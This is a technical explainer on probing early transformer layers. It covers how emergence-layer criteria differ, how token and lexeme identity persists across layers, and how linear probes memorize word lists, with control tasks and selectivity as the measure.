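# Word identity and vocabulary memorization in probes of early transformer layers

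## What does a layer-wise probe measure, and when is a concept said to emerge?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to test whether they carry information about some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a sentence is true. A layer-wise study trains one probe for each layer of the model and compares the scores. If the probes do badly in the early layers and well in the middle ones, researchers usually say that the concept emerges in the middle. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, which have since become a standard way to study where in a network a piece of information appears.

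The earliest layers carry an almost exact record of which word is present, so a probe can score well there by learning which words go with which label. The concept then seems to emerge in an earlier layer than the one where the model computes it.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a whole word or a piece of a word at one position. A word type is a distinct vocabulary item, counted once however often it occurs. If every word is a single token, "the dog saw the other dog" has six tokens and four word types. Token identity is the information about which vocabulary item is at a given position.

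The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of several hundred or thousand numbers) for every vocabulary item. Every occurrence of "dog" gets the same vector. BERT and GPT-2, two older models often used in this literature, also add a vector for the token's position, while many newer models handle position inside the attention step. Layer 0 is the output of this look-up, and it does not depend on the neighbouring words.

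The layers above work by addition. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds two contributions to it. Attention brings in a weighted mix of information from other positions (only earlier ones, in GPT-style models). A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position on its own. Leaving out some normalization steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the state after layer ℓ as

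h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of [ Attention(k) + MLP(k) ]

where h(0) is the embedding. Attention is thus the only route by which the words around "dog" can change the vector at "dog", and anything that depends on the sentence has to arrive through it. The formula also keeps h(0) in the sum all the way up. Later layers may cancel it or drown it out, but they do not start from a blank vector, and a probe at layer 10 may still be picking up the word itself.

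### One probing run, step by step

In a typical probing run, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether the activations of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with 16 layers, separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. The run uses 240 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

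1. Run every sentence through the model and save the residual stream at each layer. Reblitz-Richardson averages over all positions, which gives one vector per sentence per layer. Studies that classify single words keep the vector at that word instead.
2. Leave the model's own weights frozen. As Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, explain, this prevents the model from rearranging its representations to suit the probing task.
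3. For each layer, fit a separate linear classifier on the training sentences. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses a label by whether the total is positive.
4. Score each classifier on sentences that played no part in its training.
5. Plot the accuracy against depth.

Probing setups vary between papers. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, across nine models and nine datasets. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) adds a small non-linear probe alongside the linear one, includes the embedding layer, and averages over three random seeds.

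A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Guessing between two equally common labels gives 50%, but if one label is more common, always choosing it can score much higher. A high score that exceeds the baseline shows that a simple classifier can recover the property from the activations. Barez and colleagues warn that such a score does not show that the model uses the property, since later computation may never access it, and that a low score does not prove the property is absent.

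Step 4 also has a weakness, because the test sentences are new but can reuse words from the training sentences. In the moral pairs, the label depends on one word, and Reblitz-Richardson points out that a linear probe can separate such pairs using only the statistics of single words, without any information about how the words combine.

### Three criteria for the emergence layer

Researchers use several rules to decide from a curve of probe accuracies which layer a concept emerges at, and these rules can give very different answers for the same curve.

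Under the simplest rule, a concept emerges at the first layer where the probe's accuracy reaches a threshold, but there is no agreed value for that threshold. Reblitz-Richardson uses 60% on a two-way task, Jin and colleagues use 70% to mark effective comprehension, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how models add numbers, counts a piece of information as clearly represented only when the probe's accuracy is at or near 100%.

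Another rule places emergence at the layer where probe accuracy peaks. It needs no threshold, but it is unreliable when several layers score about equally well. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the scores on a synthetic benchmark are 1.000 at several late layers, so the choice among them is arbitrary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports each peak with the range of layers within one standard deviation of it. For one target, that range covers the whole network, so the paper makes no claim about depth for that target. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found the peak at the embeddings when probing Pythia-410M for signs of hallucination, and flagged this as either a real property of the embeddings or a fault in how the activations were extracted.

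Tenney and colleagues proposed a kind of average, the expected layer:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · gain(ℓ) / Σ gain(ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, 2, …, L

Here L is the last layer, and gain(ℓ) is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ. In the original version, each probe takes as input a weighted mix of layer ℓ and all layers below it, because the information may be spread over several layers and the model may discard some of it higher up. The sum starts at layer 1, so it excludes whatever the probe already gets right at layer 0. The result is roughly the depth at which the probe starts to label an example correctly, among examples that need more than the embedding. As *Derivational Probing* (2025) notes, the metric was meant to describe the broad order in which linguistic abilities appear, and it does not pinpoint the layer where a model builds a particular structure.

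The following curve is an invented example for a two-way task with balanced labels. The model has eight layers above the embedding, with a separate probe at each layer.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 68 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 86 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| Gain (points) | – | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The concept emerges at layer 1 if the threshold is 70% accuracy, and at layer 7 if the criterion is peak accuracy. The gains add up to 20 points, and the expected layer is (1·5 + 2·3 + 3·3 + 4·7 + 5·2 + 6·1 + 7·1 − 8·2) / 20 = 55/20 = 2.75.

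Each answer is also fragile. A threshold of 60% would move the emergence layer to 0, one of 80% would move it to 4, and at 95% the concept would never emerge. Accuracy at the layer 7 peak is only one point higher than at layer 6, which is about the standard error of either score on a test set of 1,000 examples. The expected layer depends on accuracy in the top layer. If accuracy had stayed at 90% in layer 8, the expected layer would be 71/22, or about 3.2. Drops in accuracy near the top of the network are common with single-layer probes. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which computes gains by subtracting each layer's accuracy from the next layer's, reports that accuracy typically peaks at intermediate depth and then declines.

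Some other variants have confusingly similar names. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, define a "belief point" as the layer with the steepest single-step rise in the average probe score on positive examples. This score measures how far an activation points along the probe's direction, not accuracy, but applying the same rule to the invented accuracies would give layer 4. Jin and colleagues look for a "jumping point", the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before, and the invented curve has none. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses a centre of mass that weights each layer by its accuracy instead of its gain. This gives about 4.2 for the invented curve and would give 4.0 for a completely flat one, so the measure barely reflects where the improvement happens.

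A statement that a concept "emerges at layer 4" is therefore incomplete without the rule used to choose that layer. Word identity also affects some rules more than others. If a probe scores high at layer 0 because it recognizes words, that directly lowers the threshold layer. It affects the peak less, and the expected layer excludes the layer-0 score by definition.

### Two concepts: animals and subjects

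Suppose that one probe has to decide whether a noun names an animal, and another whether a noun is the subject of its clause.

A word alone is nearly always enough to tell whether it names an animal. "Dog" names an animal in almost any sentence, and only a few words like "bat" or "seal" need context. A probe for this concept should therefore score well at layer 0, and it is reasonable to say that the information is available there.

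Subjecthood, by contrast, depends on the sentence. "Dog" is the subject of "the dog chased the cat" and the object of "the cat chased the dog". Since its embedding is the same in both, no probe given only the embedding can be right about both. In real text, though, nouns for people and animals tend to be subjects and nouns for things tend to be objects, so a probe that has learned this tendency will usually be right without any information about the sentence.

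Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, measured how much this matters in BERT and GPT-2. For every layer, they trained a small non-linear probe on 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns from annotated English text. They trained another probe on the word embeddings alone, without position, and called a test noun prototypical if its actual role matched this probe's prediction. Both nouns are prototypical in "the chef chopped the onion", and neither is in "the onion chopped the chef".

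For prototypical nouns, accuracy was high from layer 0 onward. For other nouns, the early layers mostly reflected the word's usual role, and the probes could recover the correct role only in higher layers. The large majority of nouns are prototypical, so the average over all nouns was high at every layer. Applying a threshold to that average would have placed subjecthood at the bottom of the network. When subject and object were swapped, the same probes classified both versions of the sentence with high accuracy in the higher layers, which the words alone cannot explain.

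These models are small and date from 2018 and 2019, but current work shows the same pattern of early scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) trained probes to classify text by six levels of cognitive demand. Accuracy was already well above chance (16.7%) at the earliest layers, which the paper attributes to surface cues in the vocabulary.

### Three sources of probe accuracy

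A correct answer from a probe can come from three places, and the accuracy figure does not separate them.

- **A memorized word list.** The probe learns a separate label for each word type in the training data: "dog" yes, "table" no, "horse" yes. All it needs is activations that tell the words apart. The labels could be random and it would still work, which is the idea behind the control tasks of a later section.
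- **Type-level information.** This is what a word's embedding carries about it in every context. Related words tend to have related embeddings, so a probe trained on "dog" and "horse" may well classify "goat" correctly without having met it. The tendency of "chef" to be a subject belongs here too.
- **Contextual information.** This depends on the rest of the text, as with the actual role of "chef" in a given sentence.

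| Source | Present at layer 0? | Extends to words outside the training data? | Separates two uses of the same word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized word list | yes | no | no |
| Type-level information | yes | yes | no |
| Contextual information | no | yes, if the probe has found a general rule | yes |

If a model adds position vectors at layer 0, a probe there can use a word's position as well as its identity, so it is not strictly a lookup table from words to labels. It can learn, for instance, that English subjects tend to come early.

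Whether a high score at layer 0 is a problem depends on the claim. Type-level information is the concept itself for "names an animal", so only a memorized word list would mislead. Neither type-level information nor a memorized list is the right kind of evidence for "is the subject". Often one cannot tell from the score which of them the probe is using. For example, Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0 of BERT, and both could contribute to that figure.

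A low score at layer 0 is easier to interpret. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes on the model Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens of its answer remained. The error was high in the early layers and fell mostly in the middle third of the network, so the paper concludes that the signal is not a property of the current token alone.

The mixture of sources can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the two main layers of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, for parts of speech. Plain accuracy was slightly higher in the lower layer, 97.2% to 96.6%. When they subtracted the accuracy that the same kind of probe reached on random labels for each word type, the upper layer scored higher, 31.4 points to 26.0. They suggest that word identity is easier for probes to access in the lower layer.

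## How much do early layers reveal about which word they are reading?

A linear probe on the first few layers of a language model can usually identify the token at a position from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The probe does worse on later layers, though the decline is not steady. In several recent models, its score is lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovers, and then drops again near the output. But when the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits a word into pieces, a probe can often identify the word better a quarter of the way through the network than at layer 0.

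### Why the embedding survives the first layers

The embedding h(0) stays in the residual stream's running sum, so whether a probe can still find it depends on what the layers have added on top. A simplified case gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that every contribution from attention or an MLP is as long as the embedding, and that all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. After ℓ layers, with two contributions each, the cosine similarity between the running vector and the embedding (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is then

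cos(h(ℓ), h(0)) = 1 / √(1 + 2ℓ)

This gives 0.58 after one layer, 0.33 after four and 0.17 after sixteen. Even a low value is enough for the probe to identify the token, as long as the right token scores higher than every wrong one. If the vectors have 4,096 dimensions and the wrong tokens have random embeddings, a typical wrong token scores about 0.02, and the highest of 128,000 scores about 0.07. The right token's score after sixteen layers would still be more than twice that.

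In real networks, related words have similar embeddings, so the closest wrong tokens are much closer than random vectors would be. The contributions can be far longer than the embedding. A model can also cancel the embedding, but it has to learn to do so.

A comparison in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) fits this account. The paper trained probes to predict a word's lexeme, its dictionary form, so that "walk" and "walked" get the same label. In the middle layers, probes on the output of attention alone reached roughly 20 to 40% accuracy, while probes on the residual stream reached roughly 60 to 90%. The information that attention brings in from other positions is thus much less useful for identifying the current word than the full residual stream is. The comparison does not isolate the embedding, though, because the residual stream also contains the outputs of the MLPs,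 some of which may encode the word too.

### Mapping a vector back to its token

The most direct measurement on recent models comes from Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. For each layer, they trained a probe that tries to turn the vector h at a position back into the embedding of the token there:

z = W·h + b

score(v) = ⟨ z / ‖z‖ , e(v) / ‖e(v)‖ ⟩

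Here W is a square matrix, b is a constant vector, and e(v) is the row for vocabulary item v in the model's input embedding table. The score is the cosine similarity between the two. A softmax turns the scores for the whole vocabulary into probabilities, and the probe predicts the item with the highest score.

Training starts from W = I and b = 0, which leaves the vector unchanged, and a weak penalty discourages W from moving far from I. At layer 0 the probe would be right before any training, since h is the token's row in the table. All tokens share the same W and b. With vectors of 3,000 numbers, the probe has about 9 million weights, whereas an ordinary linear classifier over 128,000 tokens would need 384 million, with a separate set for each token. This design leaves little room to learn a separate answer for each word type, so a high score means that the token is still present in something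 close to its original form.

Rizwan and colleagues trained the probes on 50-token sequences of Wikipedia text. They tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, as well as two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar representations. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, then fell, and was lowest across roughly the middle half of the network. It partly recovered in the later layers and fell again near the last ones.

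The paper is inconsistent about which token the probe predicts. In the main text, the target is the current input token, but the appendix describes training sequences shifted by one position, as for predicting the next token. Only the current token fits the high scores in the earliest layers, where the model has done little of the computation needed to predict the next one.

The dip in the middle might suggest that a probe there is safe from word identity. A second experiment in the same paper speaks against this. It uses triplets of sentences, for example:

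- an anchor, "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building"
- a paraphrase, "The building contains the parked motorcycle"
- a distractor, which replaces "inside" with "outside" in the anchor

A layer passes the test for a triplet if its vectors for the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. It fails when shared words affect these distances more than shared meaning does. Rizwan and colleagues found the most failures in the same middle layers where the token was hardest to recover.

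The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The token probe succeeds only if a single linear map can take the vector back to the input table. The triplet test compares vectors with each other, and two sentences that share most of their words can still have similar vectors after the network has transformed them. A concept probe works on the same vectors as the triplet test and doesn't need to map them back to the input table, so it may still be able to use shared vocabulary at a depth where the token probe does badly.

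### Lexemes and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani cover more models and languages, though their models are older. The 25 models range from BERT (2018) to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 (all 2024). The languages are English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They presented the study at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

They gave each model full sentences and kept the vector at one target word. A linear probe and a small non-linear probe then used that vector to predict either the word's lexeme or its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Both probes have separate weights for every label, unlike the probe of Rizwan and colleagues. The English data contain 7,848 lexemes but only eight inflection categories.

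In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with about 80 to 100% accuracy at layer 0, and accuracy was lower in the last layer of every model. The path between the two varied, as these linear-probe accuracies (%) for seven of the models show:

| Model | Layer 0 | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2-XL | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
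| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |

The three older models decline from each measured depth to the next. The four from 2024 all fall to a low point somewhere between a quarter and half of the way up, partially recover, then drop again. Rizwan and colleagues found the same pattern with a different probe and different text, so it is unlikely to be an accident of either method. Five depths per model are too few to locate the low point exactly.

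A word's identity can still be present when a linear probe scores low. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B's layers, the linear probe identified 61% of lexemes and the non-linear probe 90%. For BERT-Base the figures were 67% and 81%, while in Pythia-6.9B the linear probe did slightly better than the non-linear one. Li and Subramani warn that some of the non-linear probe's extra accuracy comes from memorization. This hardly weakens the evidence that word identity is present, because a probe cannot memorize labels for words with indistinguishable vectors. So in at least some models, the middle layers keep the word's identity in a form that a linear probe cannot easily use.

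Linear probes for inflection, by contrast, stayed between roughly 90 and 100% accurate in English at every depth. Most other languages looked similar, though Turkish was somewhat lower. Li and Subramani favour the interpretation that models retain grammatical features while representing the exact word less directly in deeper layers. They also point out that the contrast may partly reflect task difficulty, since telling apart thousands of lexemes is much harder than choosing among eight inflections, and rare lexemes account for most of the errors.

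They also computed selectivity, the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on random labels for each word form. For lexemes they describe it as close to zero throughout, and in the English tables it never exceeds about 18 points. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the high early accuracy. But low selectivity is hard to avoid in this task, because a probe that recognizes "walked" can attach the label "walk" or a random label to it about equally well. The real labels are easier to learn only because "walk", "walked" and "walking" share one. The Chinese data have almost as many lexemes (11,184) as word forms (11,237), so the two tasks are nearly the same, and the linear probe's selectivity for Qwen2.5-1.5B is within 0.3 points of zero at every depth. In Russian, with almost three forms per lexeme, selectivity reaches 22 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Turkish has about as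 many forms per lexeme as Russian, but its selectivity stays near zero in the Qwen models, perhaps because its dataset is only a ninth of the size.

For inflection, selectivity was mostly between 40 and 60 points, but it was lower in the earliest layers of the newer models. At layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 91% on the real inflection labels with a selectivity of only 4 points, so it scored about 87% on random labels. A quarter of the way up the model, it scored 97% on the real labels and about 46% on the random ones. Accuracy on the real labels changed little between these layers, but a probe could have reached that accuracy by memorizing words much more easily at layer 0.

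Li and Subramani also report the steepest loss of lexeme accuracy for Turkish, from 95% to 25%, but their tables only partly support this. Linear probes on Turkish end between 61 and 80% in the last layer, much like the English ones. The non-linear probes end between 23 and 44%, but they start at only 46 to 60%. The tables therefore provide little evidence that word identity disappears from the vectors faster in Turkish than in other languages.

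### The training objective changes the curve

An older experiment suggests why a model would lose information about a word's identity. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same small architecture, with six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, on the same text with three objectives. One model predicted the next word, as GPT-style models do. Another filled in masked words, as BERT does. The third translated text, and they examined its encoder, which processes the source sentence.

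They measured token identity without a probe. They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between the token and its cluster:

I(token; cluster) = H(token) − H(token | cluster)

H(token) is the uncertainty about the token's identity, and H(token | cluster) is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster is known. The difference is large when knowing the cluster is enough to identify the token.

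In the next-word model, this quantity fell from layer to layer. It fell much less sharply in the translation model, and in the masked-word model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues found very similar curves when they counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences of the word with 9,000 occurrences of the ten tokens whose embeddings were closest to it. For "is", these tokens included "are", "was" and "were".

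The recovery is possible because a single position can lose information about its token and get it back through attention, from other positions that still carry clues about that token. This is consistent with the rule that further processing cannot create information about the input that an earlier layer has lost, because the rule applies to all positions of a layer taken together.

Voita and colleagues attribute the differences to what each model has to output. A next-word model needs a vector at "dog" that predicts what follows, and much about "dog" itself is irrelevant to that. A masked-word model has to produce the word at its own position, so its top layers need to represent the word's identity again. In a translation model, the exact source word remains useful to the part that writes the translation.

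Later results only partly agree with this. Li and Subramani probed saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, both next-token models, and found that lexeme accuracy was higher early in pretraining than late. That fits the idea that models learn to discard the word as they get better at prediction. But the next-token models of Rizwan and colleagues partly recover the token in their later layers, which the 2019 next-word model did not. And BERT, a masked-word model, shows no recovery of the lexeme at the top in the table above. BERT applies one more transformation between its last layer and its output, so part of the reconstruction may happen there, outside the layers that a layer-wise probe covers. Differences in size and in the measure of identity could also matter. The training objective clearly affects the curve, but knowing the objective is not enough to predict the curve for a new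 model, so it is safest to measure it.

### Words made of several tokens

All of these curves are averages, so they don't show that token identity disappears early at one group of positions. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is close in meaning to the whole word. A GPT-style model attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so it can put the word together only at the last piece.

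In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector at the last position also contains information about the pieces before it, such as whether the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" also contains "Star". They trained linear probes for every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b on 428,000 tokens of mixed text. Separate probes predicted the current token, each of the three before it, and the next one.

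Contrary to their expectations, Feucht and colleagues found that at the last token of names and multi-token words, the probes quickly became worse at identifying both the current token and the preceding ones. In their summary, they place this drop around layer 10 of 32-layer models. Probe accuracy declined gradually across ordinary text, and it dropped much less or not at all at the first and middle tokens of names.

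Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the drop occurred because the probes saw too few names in training. Rare names should have lowered the probes' accuracy at the first and middle tokens too. And for Llama-2-7b, the token sequences inside and outside the names were about equally rare in the training text, and the drop remained after the researchers removed the few common sequences.

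They suggest that the model overwrites the pieces while it forms a representation of the whole word or name. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than for the drop itself. A score based on the drop recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in a set of Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7b, so the score is far from a reliable sign that the model has assembled a word. The experiments cover only two Llama models and names that those models knew.

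Li and Subramani trained probes to identify the lexeme of a whole word, using the vector at the last token when a word had several. At layer 0 that vector contains only the last token, so scores are poor in languages whose words the tokenizer often splits. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B identified 32% of Russian lexemes at layer 0 and 96% a quarter of the way through the model. The score rose from 48% to 94% in German and from 54% to 94% in French. Together, the two studies suggest that in the early layers the last position loses the identity of the token and gains the identity of the word, but no single experiment shows both changes. The evidence for the loss comes from Llama models in English, and the gain is clearest in Qwen models in other languages.

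This matters for a probe that reads one vector per word. Suppose the tokenizer keeps "dog" whole but splits "salmon" so that it ends in "mon". At layer 0, the probe for "names an animal" can classify "dog" correctly, but it gets almost no information from "mon". A few layers later, it can classify both. Accuracy averaged over many words would then rise through the early layers only because the model takes time to put split words together. The rise could be mistaken for the concept emerging there, even though whether a word names an animal is type-level information for whole and split words alike. Separate accuracy curves for the two groups would reveal the cause.

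In a GPT-style model, a probe at the first piece of a split word has no access to the rest of the word at any layer. Averaging over all positions, as Reblitz-Richardson does for whole sentences, includes the earlier pieces, even those that a probe can no longer recover from the last position. Although the vector at the last piece loses token identity early, a probe can still memorize words. If the vector now identifies "salmon" instead of "mon", the probe can learn a label for "salmon".

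Split words also complicate comparisons between models. In Li and Subramani's English data, BERT's tokenizer splits about 7% of words, Llama 3.1's about 36% and GPT-2's about 42%. Even if two models process an animal word the same way once they have assembled it, a probe could find a later emergence layer in the model whose tokenizer splits more words.

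## How does a probe memorize a vocabulary, and how can that be measured?

A linear probe can memorize a list of words because the vectors it reads have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, often more than the number of words in the dataset. Researchers measure memorization by giving each word type a random label and training the same kind of probe on those labels. The labels follow no rule, so the probe can beat guessing only by recognizing words it saw in training.

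### How many words a linear classifier can fit

For a two-way task, a linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the vector at a word, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The sign of the result decides the label. If the vectors had only two dimensions, the probe's boundary would be a straight line with one label on each side. For any three points that are not on one line, each of the eight possible labellings has a straight line that fits it. Four points always have at least one labelling that no line fits. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

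The argument carries over to more dimensions. To fit n words with labels y = +1 or −1, it is enough to solve

w·x(i) + b = y(i), for i = 1, …, n

These are n equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant. They have a solution for every choice of labels if n is at most d + 1 and the vectors are in general position, meaning that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. BERT-Base and the smallest GPT-2 have vectors of 768 numbers, so a linear probe on them can fit any two-way labelling of 769 word vectors in general position.

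Beyond d + 1 points, some labellings become impossible, but at first only a few. Out of 2ⁿ labellings, a linear classifier can fit

2 · Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. For four points in a plane, that is 14 of 16. The share reaches one half at n = 2(d + 1), which is 1,538 words for vectors of 768 numbers and 8,194 words for the 4,096 numbers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe that cannot fit every word may still get most of them right.

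Tasks with more than two labels work much the same way. The probe has a separate set of weights for each label, and each set has to give 1 for its own words and 0 for the rest.

### Why repeated words turn memorization into test accuracy

A dataset might contain 500 single-token nouns, each assigned a label by a coin flip. Each noun occurs in 20 different sentences, which makes 10,000 examples. A random split puts 8,000 in the training set and 2,000 in the test set.

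At layer 0 of a model without position vectors, all occurrences of "dog" have the same vector. The training set therefore contains only 500 distinct points, well below the limit of 769, and the probe can fit all of their labels. Every noun almost certainly has at least one of its 20 occurrences in the training set, so every test vector is an exact copy of a training vector. The probe scores 100% on sentences outside the training set, even though the labels are meaningless.

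If each noun occurred only once, the probe could fit the training labels perfectly but would get about 50% on the test set. Holding out test sentences, the usual safeguard against memorization, fails here because the probe memorizes words, and the same words appear in both the training and test sentences.

Memorization also helps with labels that depend on the sentence. Suppose the task is to tell subjects from objects, and each of the 500 nouns appears in its more common role 80% of the time. A probe that has memorized each noun's more common role will score 80% at layer 0, where it has no information about the rest of the sentence.

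In higher layers, the context changes the vector at each occurrence of "dog", and memorization becomes harder. A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose that the n words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that the context adds a random vector of length σ to each occurrence. The smallest weights that fit the words themselves are w = Σ y(i)·x(i), a vector of length √n. The random part then shifts the probe's output by about σ√(n/d), while the output for the word alone is +1 or −1. This gives

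accuracy on random labels ≈ Φ( √(d/n) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 500 nouns and 768 dimensions, accuracy is 99% if the contextual part is half as long as the word's own vector, 89% if they are equally long, and 73% if it is twice as long. With 4,096 dimensions, the last figure rises to 92%. Real networks do not add random vectors, and part of what they add depends on the word itself, which makes memorization easier than in this calculation. It still gives a reason to expect the most memorization in the lowest layers and in the widest models.

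### The control task

Hewitt and Liang made random labels for word types into a standard control, which they called a control task. For every word type v in the vocabulary, they draw a label C(v) at random, independently of all other words. Every occurrence of the word then gets that label, whatever the sentence:

control labels for the words x(1), …, x(T) = C(x(1)), …, C(x(T))

They train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels, and define

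selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. They draw the random tags in proportion to how often each tag occurs in real text, so that guessing is about equally useful in both tasks. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb throughout the corpus, and "ran" as a plural noun. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same construction to expose a shortcut in which a probe learns to map "walk" to "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence.

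Some tasks, such as dependency edge prediction, need a different kind of random label. In this task, the probe has to find the word that a given word grammatically depends on, so the answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assign each word type one of three rules: every occurrence attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

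Even a perfect memorizer cannot know the random label of a word that is missing from the training set. If s is the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in training, and g is the accuracy of guessing on the others, the ceiling on control accuracy is

ceiling = s + (1 − s)·g

For example, if each of the 500 nouns occurred only three times, about 4% of the test examples would have their noun's other two occurrences in the test set too. The ceiling would then be 0.96 + 0.04 · 0.5, or 98%.

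When no test word occurs in training, s is zero and the ceiling is no higher than guessing, so random labels no longer measure memorization. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed ten models in this setting for 58 properties of words, mostly human ratings such as how concrete or pleasant a word is. Each word contributed one vector per layer, so the probes were always tested on new words. The paper scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average rating, and negative for worse ones.

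With the ratings shuffled among the words, R² was between −0.58 and −0.01. These values reflect how badly each probe overfits the shuffled ratings. Because they are negative, subtracting them makes every selectivity score higher than the raw score. The subtraction also changed which layers ranked best. In the BERT-style models, the last fifth of the layers contained 30% of the best layers by raw R² but only 7% by selectivity. These selectivity scores therefore cannot be compared with scores from studies in which words recur.

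### Which probes memorize least

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the lower of ELMo's two main layers, with 39,832 training sentences of newspaper text. These are their part-of-speech results, in percent for the accuracies and in points for selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
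| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP adds only 0.1 points on the real tags but 21.6 on the random ones, so almost all of the MLP's extra capacity is useful only for memorizing. The linear probe's 71.2% on the random tags is far above guessing, although the text contains far more word types than the vectors have dimensions. A probe does not have to memorize the whole vocabulary to score this well, because a small number of common words make up much of any text.

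Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units was the most effective limit on the MLP. All information about the word must then pass through 10 numbers, which are enough for real tags, because these group similar words together, but not for thousands of unrelated assignments. Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to memorize random ones. On dependency edges, the smaller training sets reduced accuracy on the real task too much, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better.

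Dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers to zero during training, was the most popular limit at the time. It slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on parts of speech, though it helped the linear probe. Stopping training early made little difference to selectivity on parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that even the methods that worked did so only over a narrow range of settings, so regularizing a probe does not guarantee that it will memorize less.

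The rank limit does little to stop a two-way probe from memorizing words. It restricts how many directions in the vector space the probe can use, and a linear classifier with two labels needs only one. For a concept such as "names an animal", the probe can choose that direction freely from all d dimensions, so it can still memorize d + 1 words. Weight decay, smaller training sets, and reducing the vectors to a few dimensions without using the labels can still limit memorization.

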